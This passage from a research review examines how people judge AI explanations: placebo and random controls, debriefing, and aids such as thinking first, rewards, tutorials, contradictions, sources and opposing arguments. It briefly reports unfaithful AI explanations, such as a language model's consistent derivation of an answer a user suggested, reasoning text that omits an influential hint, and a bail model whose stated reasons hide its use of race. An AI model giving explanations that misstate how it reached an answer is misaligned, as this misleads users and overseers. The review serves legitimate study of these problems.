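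Kosch and colleagues also show how to distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". For the number of puzzles solved in the second experiment, the Bayes factor favoured no difference by 7.7 to 1. For the webcam group's expectations in the first experiment, it was only 1.2 to 1, so the data hardly favoured either. Both results were non-significant, but only the first is evidence of no difference. The ratio depends on what size of difference the researchers consider likely beforehand.

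Later experiments found high expectations again, with small effects on performance or none. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed up briefly. They responded slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurately (90.1% against 89.4%) when they thought an AI was active. They expected to do better with the AI even if they had read that it made performance worse. In an online follow-up, all participants answered questions about this negative description. Those who had to get every answer right before continuing were less optimistic than those who could continue regardless, so some of the optimism may have come from careless reading.

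von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and described it in two of three rounds as AI-assisted. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. Speed and accuracy didn't change significantly, and neither did ratings of workload and usability, but in interviews some students described the supposedly AI-assisted mouse as smoother or faster. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed small effects, and von Felten and colleagues note that their non-significant results do not confirm that there were none.

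In most experiments on explanations, every group believes it has the same AI, so this effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. If the explanation itself makes the AI seem more capable, however, the effect doesn't cancel, and some of the benefit of having any explanation might be a placebo effect in this second sense. To help detect this, researchers could show people a sample explanation and then ask, before the task begins, how well they expect to do.

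### How often researchers use these controls

Placebo and random controls are uncommon. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for non-medical user studies that dealt with placebos and found 27. Four of these compared a working system with a sham one. Sperrle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that presented new explanation systems, in addition to the 21 comparative studies mentioned earlier. Only one of the 35 discussed the fidelity of its explanations.

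*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers with user studies. It recommends including a group without explanations, and also random explanations when a study compares several methods. In 2025, Shymanski and colleagues still described placebic explanations as "relatively underutilized". In one of the few studies they cite, placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

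### Telling participants afterwards

These controls usually involve deception, so researchers debrief participants by telling them afterwards what was false. Kosch and colleagues let participants withdraw their data after the debriefing, and Kloft and colleagues asked for consent again. When a false explanation makes a claim about the world, such as a reason to believe a false headline, the debriefing also has to correct that specific claim, because participants who learn only that some explanations were false may continue to believe the false ones.

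Researchers can also use the debriefing to ask whether participants noticed the deception, but the answers are affected by whether they ask before or after revealing it. Von Felten and colleagues asked before, and none of the 28 students had suspected anything. Kloft and colleagues asked after. Of their 64 participants, 27 said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 reported some suspicion and 10 said they had not believed in it.

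The experiments differed in other ways, including how elaborate the deception was. Von Felten and colleagues staged a small setup error to make theirs convincing. But people who have just learned that they were deceived may overstate how much they suspected, so the number who report suspicion before the debriefing is the better measure of noticing. A good first question is an open one, such as "Did anything about the explanations seem odd?", because asking directly about deception may itself make people suspicious.

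## What helps people notice: time, incentives, training and opposing arguments

Researchers have tried to help more people notice bad explanations, with methods such as slowing them down, paying them more, training them or showing them arguments against the advice. Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people catch wrong advice, which they can do without reading the explanation. If someone believes a false explanation of correct advice, the experiment doesn't record a mistake. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about unfaithful explanations.

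Explanations can make wrong advice harder to reject even when people have the information to check it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants from their CVs and a system's suitability scores. For three applicants, the score was 40% lower than it should have been. People who also saw explanations stayed closer to these wrong scores than people who saw only the scores. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference.

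### Whether people read the explanation at all

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found almost by accident that explanations get little attention. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts counted for or against it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

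The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to identify careless participants. It told readers to pick the answer that contradicted both the student's data and the AI. Of the participants who saw this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

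The 87% figure probably overstates how inattentive people were. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on. Some people may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues accept that they hid it too well.

On average, people took about half as long to make their second choice when the AI agreed with their first. That is a sensible way to save effort if the only aim is to catch wrong advice. But it means people rarely examine the reasons for advice they already agree with, so they are unlikely to notice a false reason for a right answer.

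Final choices made in under two seconds were right more often (75.1%) than those that took more than 20 seconds (66.8%). Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship between time and accuracy in a small fact-checking experiment (r = 0.099).

The explanations that took the longest to read were not the most helpful for judging the advice. People spent about four times as long on their second choice with the text explanation as with no explanation. With the text, people without AI experience switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they were right (73.3% of the time) as when it was right and they were wrong (76.7%). For people with AI experience, the figures were 36.9% when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was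 right. These are exploratory comparisons of small groups, but they suggest that getting people to read an explanation may just give it more chance to persuade them.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to get people to think for themselves before the AI could influence them. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

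In the ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared at once, in one case with a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three designs made people work for the advice or wait for it. People had to click a button to see it, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly "processing the image". These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Thinking-first designs |
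|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: chose the correct ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three thinking-first designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points, with no significant differences among them. But people without AI still did much better on these meals, choosing the correct ingredient 49% of the time.

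Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both kinds of design. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. The drop could be due to chance, but if real, it would cancel most of the gain on the meals the AI got wrong. Designs like these make most sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

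Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. This holds for the full task, which included picking the best replacement, but not for the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, these people's success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. On the simpler choice, the gains were similar, at 21 points for people who enjoy demanding thinking and 17 for others.

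People could have caught the AI's mistakes by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the rice was missing. But they could equally have worked out their own answer and stuck to it without reading the explanation. The experiment therefore shows that thinking first helps people resist wrong advice, but not that it makes them better judges of explanations. If the AI had given the right ingredient and a made-up reason, people who had already reached the same answer might have been even less likely to question the reason.

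### Rewards and the cost of checking

People may skip checking because it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it displayed went through a wall.

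In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits on 50 × 50 grids, but there was no clear reduction on 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 grids. This fits the idea that people weigh up effort. Anyone can solve a small maze alone, but in a large one, following a highlighted path is much quicker than searching for the way out.

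The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. Another 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. The group was very small and each person saw only three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people will use a warning they can see at a glance.

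Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward, paying 114 people 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. The estimated effect was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), compared with 2.47 for showing the path. If these figures are log-odds, as seems likely from their size, the higher bonus would reduce a 50% rate of accepting wrong exits to about 28%, while showing the path would reduce it to about 8%. Making the exits easier to check therefore seems to have reduced errors more than multiplying the reward by 50.

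All of these results concern detecting wrong advice, which people can do whether or not the path is faithful. A path that reaches an exit of the maze without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, even if the AI guessed the exit and a separate program drew the path afterwards. A larger bonus would not help people discover that the path was produced this way. Levy and colleagues offered a bonus for working out which sentence had influenced a model's reasoning, and people who took longer or had more experience did no better.

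### Teaching people what the model has learned

Lai and Tan's hotel-review workers had little idea which words indicate a fake review. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested whether teaching people this before the task would help. It reports three experiments, each with 480 online workers, using hotel reviews and a simple classifier that was right 86.3% of the time.

One tutorial listed guidelines from research papers, such as that genuine reviews are more specific about where things are and fake ones use more superlatives. In other tutorials, workers guessed whether each of ten reviews was fake. They then saw the answer and the review's ten most important words, colored red if the classifier associated them with fake reviews and green if it associated them with genuine ones.

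After a tutorial, workers who judged new reviews without help were right about 60% of the time. Every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for a tutorial with randomly chosen reviews. Using algorithms to choose reviews that covered the classifier's main patterns did not produce better results.

In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial with both guidelines and examples, then judged new reviews with varying amounts of help. Blue highlighting, which didn't show whether a word counted towards "fake" or "genuine", did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no help. Red and green highlighting raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's label, a statement of its accuracy and the guidelines did not significantly improve on that.

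Lai and colleagues see an advantage in this, because trained people can do well with highlighting alone and so keep more control over the decision. But the colours nearly reveal the classifier's label. Their sample review, which the classifier calls deceptive, has seven red words and three green ones. Someone who just counts colours will often follow the classifier without learning anything about how people lie.

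The tutorials also taught people patterns without explaining them. The classifier treats "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay mention the city instead of particular places. In interviews with 16 engineering students, all 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why certain words counted. One had memorised "I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

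Even a memorised list could help someone recognise an unfaithful explanation. A person who knows that the classifier counts "Chicago" heavily could become suspicious if the highlighting skips it and marks "the" and "desk". None of the three experiments included random highlighting, so they don't show whether trained people would notice. The method would also work only if the tutorial were faithful. If a company trained its users on false highlighting, they would learn to expect it, and faithful highlighting might look wrong to them.

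### Length, contradictions and sources

People without training have to go by what they can see in an explanation, and some of the features they respond to are poor guides. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) varied the length and wording of language models' explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

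The wording of the model's uncertainty also strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. They were least confident in answers that came with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording expressed high confidence. That is a reasonable response, but it helps people notice mistakes only if the model is right more often when its wording is more confident.

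Contradictions are a better cue. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants treated contradictions as a sign of unreliability and looked for sources to check what they had read. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions and responses from an invented language model called Theta, varying whether its answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

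Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

Suppose someone asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The model answers no, but its explanation lists three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. A reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can still see that the answer doesn't follow. The contradiction also raises doubts about whether the explanation is faithful, since the model either compared the numbers wrongly or didn't base its answer on them.

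The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally in the responses, so consistent and inconsistent explanations may have differed in other ways, such as question difficulty. Users also can't use contradictions to detect a false explanation that is internally consistent, like Llama's complete derivation of the answer its user had suggested.

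Kim and colleagues' result for sources is more encouraging than Li and Aral's finding that references slightly raised trust in AI search answers and that a bad link made no measurable difference. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues measured which answers people relied on, while Li and Aral asked for ratings. Their participants also had a question to answer, which gave them a reason to open the links. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Even a good source only helps people check the answer, not how the model produced it, because the model may not have used that source.

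### Arguments for and against the answer

An explanation that only supports an answer does little to help readers find the answer's weak points. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether adding the case against the answer would help. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problems themselves.

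Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
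| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. But reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. By the measure in the fourth column, it helped people discriminate as much as the two-sided arguments did.

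The paper also says that explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with reasoning text and 40.9% with two-sided arguments.

People who read two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also rejected more right answers than people who saw the reasoning text. That would be a good trade if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one. With a more accurate system, the extra rejections would outweigh the benefit. If 95 of 100 answers were right and people kept the same habits, those who read two-sided arguments would reject about 31 right answers and accept 2 wrong ones, while someone who accepted everything would make only 5 mistakes. People would probably become less suspicious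 of such an accurate system, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The differences may also be partly due to chance, because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. Two-sided arguments improved discrimination by 14.6 points compared with the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 34 even if every judgement were independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone.

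Si and colleagues tested opposing arguments earlier by giving some fact-checkers explanations for and against a claim. These fact-checkers were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Opposing arguments may therefore make people more cautious in general without helping them find the mistakes.

The evidence so far is about wrong answers, but Palod and colleagues also asked a question closer to faithfulness: whether each explanation had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the arguments after R1 answered, so they were not reports of what R1 did. R1 had at least generated the reasoning texts itself before it answered.

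This doesn't prove that people preferred the less faithful explanation, because reasoning text can be unfaithful too. It is also often long and full of false starts, so people may have found it unhelpful because it was hard to read. But their ratings did not depend on whether the explanation came from the model that gave the answer. Two-sided arguments have the same problem, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote those as well. People can learn from a good argument that an answer is wrong without learning anything about how the model arrived at it.

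### Changing the input and predicting the output

To tell whether an explanation is faithful, a user has to compare it with what the model does. In the earlier example, two classifiers highlighted "luxury" in a review, but only one relied on it. A user who could delete the word and run the classifier again would see the difference. Lai and colleagues suggest letting people add or remove words, though they did not test this.

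Users should predict the result of a test before they see it. If an explanation lists "luxury" as the decisive word, the probability should fall sharply when that word is removed. If it barely changes, the explanation is doubtful. People who don't predict first can easily invent a reason for any result, as some data scientists did when they looked at charts with rearranged names.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of a question. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about −3 to 7 points, even assuming all the predictions were independent. The explanations may have helped a little, but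 far less than the rise in confidence suggested.

That experiment did not compare faithful explanations with false ones, so it can't show whether people would reject an explanation that led them to wrong predictions. There is better evidence that people can learn a model's behaviour when it follows a simple rule. In the experiment with huskies and wolves, the most helpful saliency maps made people much better at predicting the classifier's outputs.

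Editing the input doesn't always reveal what a model used. Deleting a word that the classifier used may not change the label if another word is enough to produce it. Language models are harder to test because their answers can vary from run to run. Suppose a hint in the question raises the chance of a certain answer from 60% to 95%. A user who deletes the hint and reruns the question once will still get that answer 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the hint's effect, the user would need nearly 20 runs with the hint and as many without it. Few people would do this by hand, but software could do it and show the two rates side by side.

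Users also have to know what to change. If a reasoning text leaves out the hint, its readers have no reason to try deleting the hint from the input. The law students who judged the bail model were better placed because they already worried that it might use race. If they had been able to enter a young, childless man with no convictions who paid no rent, they could have changed his recorded race and seen the label switch between "risky" and "not risky". Going by the explanation they saw, which mentioned only acceptable features, they would have expected no change.
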